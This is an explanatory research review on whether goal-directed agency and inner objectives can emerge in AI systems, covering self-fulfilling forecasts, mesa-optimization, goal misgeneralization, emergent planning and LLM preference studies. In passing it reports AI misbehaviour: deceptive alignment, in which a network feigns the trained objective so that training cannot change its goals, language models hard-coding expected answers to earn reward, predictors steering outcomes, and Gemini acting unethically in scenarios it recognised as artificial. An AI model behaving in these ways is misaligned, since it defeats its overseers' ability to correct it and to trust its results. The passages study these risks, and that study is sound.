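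The two predictors respond to different slopes. If *p* changes slightly, the loss changes at the rate

(*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.8 × ln((1 − *p*) / *p*).

The first term treats the chance of a run as fixed. The second comes from the forecast's effect on the customers. At *p* = 0.1 the terms are −0.89 and +1.76. Retraining on observed outcomes uses only the first term, which is negative, so it raises *p* towards the truth. A predictor that responded to both terms would lower *p*.

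*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a powerful predictor would learn to steer in this way. In its example, a model predicts the outcome of an office dispute between Alice and Bob. If it predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he reads the prediction and spreads rumours about her, which provokes her into denouncing him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Either prediction would come true, so the essay argued that the model would choose the one that led to more predictable events.

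The author later added a note rejecting the argument. Suppose the model predicts the quarrel 70% of the time and the peace 30%. It then observes quarrels and peace in those same proportions, so training doesn't push it to change them, even if peace is easier to predict in detail. The model will get better at describing each outcome without making the easier one more common. The note is right about training that only matches observations, but other training methods do select for steering.

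Several training methods count a forecast's effect on the world towards its score. One is trial and error, in which the model announces different forecasts and engineers reward it for a low loss after the event. This is training on reward, with accuracy as the reward. Another is selection among whole models. If a bank tries a hundred forecasting models and keeps the one with the best record, a model that habitually announces 0.04 will beat an honest one, even if nobody intended this. The effect also counts if engineers estimate the slope of the loss by nudging a parameter, publishing the new forecasts and measuring the loss again, or if they calculate the gradient through a model of how customers react.

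Ordinary training on stored text does none of this, because the text already exists when the model predicts it. Even a model that trains continually on new web pages, some of which it influenced, is closer to the predictor that settles at 0.5.

Steering might also arise from a mistake in reasoning. A model may judge a forecast by how plausible the resulting future would be. For example, it might reason that predicting a bank run would cause one, that bank runs are very rare, and that it should therefore not predict one. It should instead conclude that predicting a run makes one more likely. A model that made this mistake would be choosing its output partly for its effects, although nothing in its training rewarded that. This seems possible, especially if the model reasons at length before it answers. But further training should tend to correct the mistake when it makes forecasts less accurate,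 so it is a less reliable source of agency than selection for results.

### Tests of base models

In 2026 several groups tested how well base models perform tasks that require a series of actions. The models need a *harness*, software that carries out the commands they write and adds the results to their text.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5, on real faults in published software. *Post-training* is all the training on instructions, examples and rewards that follows prediction. The base models could do several parts of the job, and the Qwen base model edited code and ran tests in a large fraction of its attempts. But the base models were much worse than the post-trained versions at recovering from failure. After a failed test, they made another valid edit 32% and 28% of the time,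 compared with 64% and 57% for the post-trained versions.

Trying again after a setback is close to what Nagel meant by persistence, so this result suggests that post-training adds something important to goal-directed behaviour. The comparison isn't exact, because the base and post-trained models used different harnesses. The base models may also have recovered less often because they didn't know how to fix the fault.

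*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) gave models many attempts at each task. The post-trained models did better with a few attempts, but in most settings the base models overtook them with more. Larger models needed fewer attempts for this to happen. For example, suppose a post-trained model always solves 60 out of 100 tasks and never solves the rest, while its base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 of them. The base model solves 9 tasks on average with one attempt at each, but about 79 with twenty.

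Such results support the view that training on reward mainly makes a model more likely to do things it could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes this view as prominent, but *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree and that some find real improvements beyond the base model. It also proves that, in the worst case, substantially improving on a base model by rewarding only final answers could take exponentially many trials.

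If the view is right, prediction supplies most of the abilities that an agent needs, but it doesn't follow that the base model is already an agent. When one attempt in ten succeeds, somebody has to recognise the successful one, and a system with the goal of fixing the fault would presumably not need twenty independent attempts and an outside judge. The researchers also gave the models their tasks, so these tests can show what the models are able to do but not whether they have goals of their own.

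*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to testing motives. It measures the gap between a model's judgment of what is right and its choice of what to do, and how much an incentive widens that gap. In the base version of OLMo-3, a fully open model, the incentive widened the gap by 0.017, with a likely range of 0.012 to 0.022. After training on example conversations, the figure was 0.015. The effect is very small, and the paper treats the base model's figure only as descriptive, because testing models through plain text completion can give misleading results.

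Even a larger effect would be hard to interpret. People in books and news reports often do wrong when they benefit from it, so a model that predicts their behaviour accurately will respond to incentives too. Recent training text may also include conversations with AI systems and records of their work. A new base model that behaves like an agent could therefore be imitating models that were trained on rewards.

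### Models that predict themselves

According to a 2026 proposal, agency could come from prediction itself. The proposal treats a language model as a system that tends to keep its predictions and its world consistent. When a harness turns the model's words into actions, the model can do this by changing the world as well as its predictions. A model that is good at predicting would also learn to predict itself, since people's behaviour often depends on what they expect the model to do.

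The proposal defines actions and goals as kinds of belief, without using a reward or utility function. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it. If I believe I am about to pick up a glass of water, I usually do. A goal is a belief that the system expects to come true and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal, because it doesn't depend on what I do, and neither is "I will freeze", because I don't expect it.

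The definitions exclude some ambitious goals. A child who dreams of an Olympic medal doesn't expect to win one, so the medal would not count as a goal. The proposed solution is to add a "drive", a persistent bias towards one belief that forces other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, to adapt to it. But a drive functions much like a preference, and the proposal doesn't yet include a mathematical account of where it would come from.

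A self-fulfilling belief also isn't enough for steering. In the bank example, raising the forecast makes a run more likely, so the forecast has the property that is supposed to define an action. But the model that settles at 0.5 never uses its influence to favor one outcome over another. The definitions show how a predictor could influence events, but they don't explain why it would use that influence toward any particular end.

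The main evidence for the proposal comes from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In tests by Google DeepMind, the model often recognised that a situation was artificial and still behaved unethically, and it did so more often when it took the situation for a puzzle or simulation than when it suspected a trap. It might have been working out which story it was in and continuing that story, as a predictor would. But a model that had learned through rewards to do whatever a puzzle seems to require would also be expected to behave this way. Gemini has had extensive post-training, and the proposal itself relies on post-training and harnesses to turn a simulator into something more like an agent. A better test would put Gemini's base model in the same situations with the same harness.

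## Can training create an inner objective that nobody specified?

A network may have to do some planning to predict what a planner will do. A network trained to win games might also learn to search through possible moves, even if nobody programmed it to. If it chose between those moves by a standard of its own, it would have an objective that no programmer wrote. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons to expect such systems, before anyone had found a clear example.

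### One optimizer inside another

Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer*, and the loss or reward that guides it the *base objective*. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that give a low loss. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The base objective stops shaping the network when training ends, so what the network does in a new situation depends on the mesa-objective.

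The two objectives can differ because training evaluates a network by its outputs. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward, but they would go to different places in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Usually many objectives fit the training situations equally well, and most are not the one the programmer intended. In an extreme case that Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, a network that understood its training would behave as if it shared the base objective so that training would not change its own objective.

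### When inner search would pay

Training has to build a search before the network can use one, so Hubinger and colleagues asked when this would be worthwhile. Their simple model measures effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of strategies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend. It spends *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that contributes *x* bits in every situation, and divides the rest among *N* situations that each need a different strategy. Each situation then receives

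(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 10*x*². With 20 situations, the best choice of *x* is 1, which gives each situation 50.5 bits, hardly more than the 50 it would get without search. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives each one 1 bit, but putting everything into search gives each one 10. Search is therefore more useful when situations are varied. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications, such as assuming that no two situations have anything in common.

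Variety requires many different situations and a process that keeps whatever copes with more of them, but it doesn't require a task objective. Natural selection can meet these requirements, and so can next-word prediction, because the training text ranges from chess games to court judgments. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) accordingly holds that mesa-optimization can happen in next-word prediction as well as in training on reward. Most artificial worlds without a score, including the beach world, meet these requirements poorly.

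Pressure for compact solutions should also favour search. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a short program that can find its way through any maze. Training that prefers simple solutions might therefore arrive at the program even if it used only one maze. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions even when nobody penalises complicated ones. In evolution, the instructions for building a brain have to fit into DNA, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter directly. But compactness alone isn't enough to produce search, since the shortest program to evolve in Tierra did nothing but reproduce.

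A small network can't store a separate answer for every case, which favours a general method, but a very small one has no room for a search. Searching also takes time and produces intermediate results that the network has to store. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect search to be more likely in networks with memory and less likely when running time is penalised. These conditions depend on how a system is built, whether or not anything scores it. The creatures on the beach had no memory, so they are poor candidates for search.

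The lack of a task objective matters more for whether training can produce a search algorithm at all. Gradient descent and evolution both work through small changes, and a partial search algorithm may be useless. Without a task objective, the environment has to reward the intermediate steps, as Avida's designers set it up to do.

Another condition that may favor an inner objective is having to reason about people, which base models meet unusually well. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a system will need some way to reason about goals and plans, and could use the same machinery to choose its own outputs. This reuse is possible but far from certain. A historian can work out Napoleon's best options at Waterloo without trying to win the battle, and a network could search for a character's best move just to predict what the character will do.

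### The human example

The argument's one familiar example comes from evolution. People use contraception, although selection favoured ancestors who reproduced. Selection has a "base objective" only loosely, because it doesn't generally maximise fitness.

Hubinger and colleagues explain the mismatch partly by the amount of calculation that pursuing reproduction directly would require. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Hunger and affection also concern things that people can perceive, whereas early humans had no way to learn from their senses that genes existed. A desire to spread genes would therefore have required a built-in theory of heredity.

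Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution didn't train brains the way gradient descent trains a network. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities, which some researchers expect because human abilities took off so quickly. Evolution shaped a learning process, and each brain then learned for itself from rewards and prediction errors. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, the time selection on genes takes to make one. Before culture began to preserve some of that learning, most of it was lost when the person died. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that acts, and no sensible developer would copy evolution's arrangement.

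Pope also rejects the analogy that treats our ancestors' environment as training and ours as deployment. A trained network usually keeps the same parameters when engineers put it in a new maze. But someone who grows up with supermarkets and contraceptives has learned from different experiences than a hunter-gatherer did. The two people are more like two networks trained on different data, which we would expect to behave differently.

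*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that understanding the mechanism behind one development in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about AI. By that standard, we would have to give up most arguments from precedent. This fairly answers Pope's strongest conclusion, that there is no reason to cite evolution at all, but it doesn't answer the point about training and use. People are therefore poor evidence of how far a network's goals will depart from its loss, though they still show that a process without foresight can produce systems that plan.

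In Pope's description, selection first produced brains with reward signals, and those signals then influenced how people's goals developed. If that is right, selection had no score of its own but produced agents by first creating a score that nobody chose.

### Does a trained system aim at its reward?

Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a better comparison for AI training. People seek pleasure, but few parents would give up their child's safety for a pill that made them feel the child was safe. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner made a related argument about AI in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would rather collect the reward and leave the pizza.

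Turner argues that training on reward won't usually produce an agent that seeks reward for its own sake. Suppose a robot has always earned its reward by delivering parcels. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to the delivery. It doesn't strengthen a tendency to break into the computer that issues rewards, because the robot has never done that. The robot may end up with a goal such as delivering parcels, or just useful habits.

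According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some programs pursue predicted reward by design, because they have a built-in planner that predicts the reward from each option and picks the option with the highest. Turner's essay now has a note limiting its argument to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and have no built-in model of the surroundings. Even for these methods the argument is not decisive, since a network could learn a model of its surroundings that includes the reward.

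Language models often find tricks that earn reward, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. That alone doesn't show that they aim at reward. A model that had learned the trick as a habit would probably still use it when it knew nobody was scoring, while a reward optimizer would have no reason to. Turner's argument also doesn't support the idea that goals need no reward, because Turner holds that reward shapes them.

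### What counts as an objective inside a system?

The definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an "explicitly represented" objective, and it is unclear whether even people have one. Someone who wants breakfast may not have a function in their brain that scores every possible outcome. If people therefore don't count as mesa-optimizers, the argument loses its best example. But if any brain activity that influences choices counts as an explicit objective, the requirement excludes very little.

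The definition is too broad in another way, since it includes gradient descent, which few people would call an agent. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no precise general definition of an optimizer. They assume that systems which search will have coherent objectives, but add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having them.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing whether changing an internal state redirects the system, since the result doesn't depend on whether we call that state explicit. Nearly all the systems tested this way learned from a reward, so these experiments can show that a system's goal can differ from its training objective, but not that goals can arise without any objective.

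### The agent that went right

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else scored. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent kept its abilities but seemed to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the experiment to explain the idea.

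More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues then tested what the agent's two parts had learned: an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the character stood beside the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the character pass through this wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases where the character got that far. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

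The actor's "goal" may have been little more than a direction of movement. A maze experiment provides better evidence of a goal because the agent headed for a particular place. After training with cheese always in the top right corner, it found its way to that corner through new mazes and ignored cheese elsewhere. Another game rewarded opening chests with keys. An agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them when it had twice as many as it could use.

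Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau's method, which compares how well a goal and a goal-free rule explain a program's behaviour. In a small grid, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a program that reliably travelled to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when it started from a new square. These results don't show whether either program was running an internal search, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

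Current AI systems go through several kinds of training in turn, which makes it harder to foresee an inner objective that nobody specified. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a small version of this problem. It trains agents to pursue one object and then another, to learn how their training history could be used to predict what they pursue in new situations.

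### Plans inside a puzzle-solver

Stronger evidence of inner planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. A network with memory, called DRC, learned the game by model-free training and has no built-in planner.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read from the network's activations where the player would go and which way each box would move. The probes revealed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. They then built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route, and altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the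 network solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 28% to 34% for random alterations. In similar levels with two routes for a box, the figures were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32%. These results show that the plans steer the network's moves. The same kind of evidence was weak for GPT-OSS-20B in its grid.

The network also learned to take extra time to plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network sometimes walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Training didn't directly reward waiting, but a better plan gained more points than the circling lost.

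That study found no sign that the network compared the values of several plans, though it reported this with low confidence. Some of the same researchers later worked out much of how the network plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that it stores its plans in grids of numbers, with one number for each square of the board. It extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps. When two paths compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

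Clearing the stored contents of the 59 grids that held paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing 37 other grids cut it by 10.5%. The researchers also multiplied the strength of the connections that extend paths by 1.4, which enabled the network to solve a 40 × 40 level after training only on 10 × 10 levels. They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

It is less clear whether this network fits the original definition. The reward penalises each step, but the strength of a stored path doesn't depend on its length. The network still favours short paths because they usually connect a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The preference for speed is therefore a by-product of how plans grow, and the network doesn't represent it as an objective. The experiments clearly show that planning can arise without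 anyone programming it, but the network's main goal, getting boxes onto targets, is the one the designers rewarded.

Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) gives some reason to think one might. In a foraging world, agents with memory, again without a built-in model, returned to places they had visited and explored where they were uncertain.

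### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

Chess provides a test closer to training by prediction. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a neural network with a programmed search. Part of the network learns to predict how often the search will examine each move. That part gets no reward of its own, although the search it imitates is designed to win.

This network looks ahead even when the programmed search is switched off. Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*). A network that learns to predict a planner's output can therefore develop some of the mechanisms a planner uses.

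But the network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of the network would have chosen. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the winning move but the final output was different. Most of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead was working normally. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to weaken the preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

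This casts doubt on the assumption that an inner search, once it exists, will determine what a system does. The chess network contains both a search and learned habits that can override it, so knowing which move the search favours isn't enough to predict the move the network will play.

### Adapting to a partner

In the Sokoban and chess experiments, the rules and the aim of the game stay the same. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to work out what kind of partner they faced without being told. The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple programs. Five random settings determined how likely a program was to cooperate in the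 first round and after each possible result of the previous round.

Training taught the agents to adapt to a partner within a single game, while their parameters stayed fixed. In effect, it produced a second learning process that worked from the history of the game. The researchers call the result an *in-context best response*, meaning that the agent finds the most profitable way to play against that partner.

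This ability had consequences that nobody had specified. The researchers froze one such agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the way its partner adapted, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two of these exploiting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. Agents trained on the full mixture of partners also came to cooperate, in experiments repeated with ten random seeds. Agents that trained only with other learning agents, or that were told whom they were playing, ended up defecting.

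One of the two training methods had planning built in. A model first learned to predict games between the simple programs. The agent then chose each action with a probability proportional to

*p*(*a*) × e^(*βQ*(*a*)),

where *p*(*a*) is the model's prediction that it will take action *a*, *Q*(*a*) is the reward it expects to follow, and *β* sets how much reward matters. If *β* is 1 and cooperating is worth one point more than defecting, cooperation becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to defection as the model predicted. The agent estimated *Q* by imagining how the game would continue, so its planning did not emerge. The other method was ordinary model-free training and gave similar results, which makes it better evidence of emergence. In both, the agents were pursuing points in the game, the objective they had been given. What emerged was a way of pursuing it, and cooperation was a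 result.

Training on prediction without reward may produce a more limited kind of inner optimizer. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and co-workers argued that transformers can carry out linear regression on examples in their input, reducing an error as they run without changing their parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues don't count this as agentic behaviour. The regression improves a prediction but doesn't steer anything in the world, and the transformer was still trained with a loss. A more direct test of emergence without an objective would be to look for plans like the Sokoban network's in creatures that evolved through survival alone.

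## What would make emergent agency general?

The Sokoban network plans well, but only to push boxes onto targets. It would need retraining to pursue a different goal, such as keeping the boxes off the targets. A general agent could take on the new goal without retraining, and that requires more than a large collection of useful behaviours.

### Habits and new goals

Suppose a rat has run through a maze many times, turning left each time to reach food. It has also explored the right-hand passage, which leads to water. If it still turns left when it is thirsty but not hungry, the turn is a habit. If it turns right, it is pursuing a different goal using something it learned while looking for food.

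Machines can have habits too, such as a fixed rule for balancing a pole hinged on top of a cart. In this standard control problem, a program pushes the cart back and forth. The rule multiplies the positions and speeds of the cart and pole by fixed numbers, then adds the results to get the size of the push. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) explains that such a rule can work without an accurate description of the pole. An engineer can pick a random, wrong description of how the pole moves and find the numbers that balance this imaginary pole. For a wide variety of wrong descriptions, the resulting numbers also balance the real one. But no rule of this kind can swing up a pole that is hanging down, because the program must add energy to lift the pole and then remove energy to stop it at the top.

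A designer or natural selection could add a separate rule for every new goal, but the number of rules would grow quickly. A delivery robot in a building with 100 rooms would need 9,900 routes to get from any room to any other, and 970,200 to go by way of a third room. With a map, it could work out each route as needed.

### Why a general agent needs a world model

Richens and colleagues proved a general version of this point. A *world model*, in their sense, estimates the probability *P* that a given action in a given situation will lead to a given next situation. Their theorem concerns agents that, for every goal of up to *n* steps, succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can see which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can reconstruct a world model from those choices, with

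error in *P* ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations, where the agent can get from any situation to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent has at least two possible actions, sees its whole situation and never chooses at random.

The proof turns goals into bets. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time, and the door closes again after each press. An observer who doesn't know the 30% figure asks the agent to step left or right and then press the button ten times. If it steps left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it steps right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. The agent can't change how often the button works, so the best it can do is pick the bet it is more likely to win.

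Stepping right wins 62% of the time when *r* is 2, and stepping left wins 65% of the time when *r* is 3. The best possible agent therefore switches from right to left between these values, which it would do only if the button worked between about 26% and 36% of the time. So the observer learns roughly how reliable the button is just by watching the agent's first step. More presses make the estimate more precise, and similar bets about every action in every situation give the whole model. An agent with a small *δ* can pick the worse bet only when the two are almost equally good.

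If *P* is 0.3, *δ* is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the error is at most 0.07. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must have an equally accurate model if it does so for all goals of up to 901 steps. But an agent whose goals all concern the next step doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, reveal nothing about the probabilities.

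They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The reconstructed models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their situation and, if *δ* is below one half, to agents that choose partly at random.

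The theorem shows that a general agent must contain a world model, not that every system with a world model is an agent. A weather-forecasting program can predict storms accurately without trying to influence the weather. Similarly, an accurate world model inside a language model wouldn't show that the language model pursues goals. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent plans with its world model, only that the agent's choices contain the information in that model.

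The theorem also covers only new goals in a familiar world. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always switch on together. An agent can reach any goal there without knowing which one triggers the other, but it needs to know this to predict what happens if somebody removes the lamp. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt to argue that coping with changed surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same ones, because the agent has to know what causes what.

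The theorem also applies to evolved animals. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have needed world models just to solve simple either-or problems on the first try, when failure could kill them. If so, natural selection could produce a world model without ever scoring predictions.

### A world model that nobody trained to predict

Freeman and colleagues showed that something similar can happen in a machine. They used the harder version of the pole problem, in which the agent must swing the pole up before balancing it. At each step, the agent received an observation of the real cart and pole only with a certain probability. The rest of the time, it received the output of a second network, which calculated a new observation from the previous observation and action, and the agent couldn't tell which kind it was receiving.

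Training adjusted both networks to increase the task reward and never compared the second network's output with what happened. The agent still solved the task most of the time when it saw one real frame in ten, and about half the time when it saw one in twenty.

The researchers tested whether the second network had become a world model by training new agents entirely inside its imaginary world and then having them control the real cart. Some could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly. This worked best when the original agent had seen only about 3% to 5% of real frames. An original agent that had seen many more didn't need a world model and didn't learn one.

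The emergent models were useful but inaccurate. In one of them, the pole came to rest at a tilt. They captured the difficult upward swing better than the balancing, which needed only an occasional real observation. They still trained agents better than a network of the same size that had explicitly learned to predict. This advantage disappeared when the predicting network was ten times wider.

The experiment removes the prediction objective but keeps the task objective, so it shows that a world model can arise as a by-product of pursuing something else. The need to survive could plausibly produce a world model in the same way in an animal that loses sight of its prey. But the pole-swinging agent learned only what its one task required, which is much less than a general agent would need.

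### Preferences that don't go in circles

An agent with many goals has to choose between them, and inconsistent choices can leave it worse off. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one they prefer. They start with a cherry, pay a penny for a banana, another for an apple and a third for a cherry. They now have the same fruit and three pence less, and they will lose another three pence each time they repeat the cycle.

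Philosophers call this a *money pump*. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines whether such cases show that rational preferences must fit expected utility theory, in which an agent gives each outcome a number and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* introduces a popular argument in AI safety that an agent that avoids such losses can be described as if it had a consistent utility function. If so, any process that weeds out wasteful behaviour should tend to produce agents that look like utility maximisers, even if nobody gave them a utility function.

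*There are no coherence theorems* objects that no theorem proves this conclusion. The argument needs a theorem showing that every agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility risks following a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The fruit example rules out circular preferences, but expected utility theory also requires *completeness*, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

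Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday and a bicycle, and still has none when £10 is added to either. Defenders of the coherence argument reply that a trader can exploit this lack of preference too. If the agent has the holiday and £10, the trader offers the bicycle for both, then the holiday for the bicycle. The agent has no reason to refuse either swap, but after both it has lost £10.

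The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has traded the holiday plus £10 for the bicycle, it refuses to trade the bicycle for the holiday alone. It avoids the loss even though it has no utility function that ranks the holiday against the bicycle. Defenders of the theorems can still say that they are sound for agents with complete preferences, but then they have to show that capable agents would have such preferences.

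The objection seems right that an agent can avoid exploitation without a single utility function, but the agent does need either a consistent ranking or a memory of what it has given up. The coherence argument doesn't explain where either would come from. Consistency alone also wouldn't show that a system has goals, since even a device that only twitches is perfectly maximising some function.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

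Engineers don't give a language model a list of how much every possible event is worth. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, investigated whether models have such a ranking anyway. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid hitting the Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a formula that gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*²:

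probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Random answers would produce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

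Mazeika and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had the model compare lives in 11 countries using a rating scale. GPT-4o favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when it had one. Mazeika and colleagues had found similar rankings when they changed the language, wording and labels of their questions, but the model still had to choose one of the options. Some of the consistency they measured may therefore come from a stable way of breaking ties.

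Forced choices can also hide a model's failure to consider the options. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found that one DeepSeek model tended to give the same letter in all 18 of their dilemmas, whichever order the options were in. Averaging over both orders made the model look almost perfectly neutral. It scored 0.06 on a decisiveness scale from 0 to 1, but 0.63 when it could reason before answering. If weaker models have this problem more often, preferences may appear to grow with scale partly because larger models are better able to answer the question.

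*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choices more realistic by requiring 20 models to start work on the tasks they chose. Circular preferences again became rarer as capability increased. When the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position, this trend weakened moderately for everyday questions and became too weak to distinguish from chance for professional tasks.

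A model can also rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven newer models that predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the winning entry would bring about a certain outcome. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. They preferred work written after a direct appeal for more effort 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could tell.

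This is strong evidence against treating such a ranking as a set of goals. A person who cared about saving lives would presumably try harder when lives depended on the result. Preferences inferred from how models act may be more informative. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from choices with uncertain outcomes and found that these described models' actions substantially better than stated preferences did.

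It is also unclear how far these preferences emerged without anyone specifying them. Wang and colleagues call many of them emergent because the training objectives don't obviously explain them. For example, models avoid tedious work more than creative work of the same length, although companies train them to be helpful assistants. But Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, so they couldn't separate the effects of prediction from those of later training.

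A model's preferences can also depend on the character it is prompted to play. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found an internal direction that tracks which task a model prefers. In one model, pushing the activations along this direction changed its choices, even when it was playing an evil character whose preferences tended to be the reverse of the usual assistant's. The model therefore seems to use some of the same mechanisms for different characters' preferences. That would suit an agent that can take on new goals, but one character's preferences may not be those of the model as a whole.

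### Keeping goals from undermining one another

An agent that can reach each of its goals separately may still reach none of them if it keeps switching between them. Suppose a robot stands halfway along a corridor, with its charger at one end and a parcel to deliver at the other. If it alternates between walking towards the charger for a minute and towards the parcel for a minute, it will reach neither, even if it knows the best route to both.

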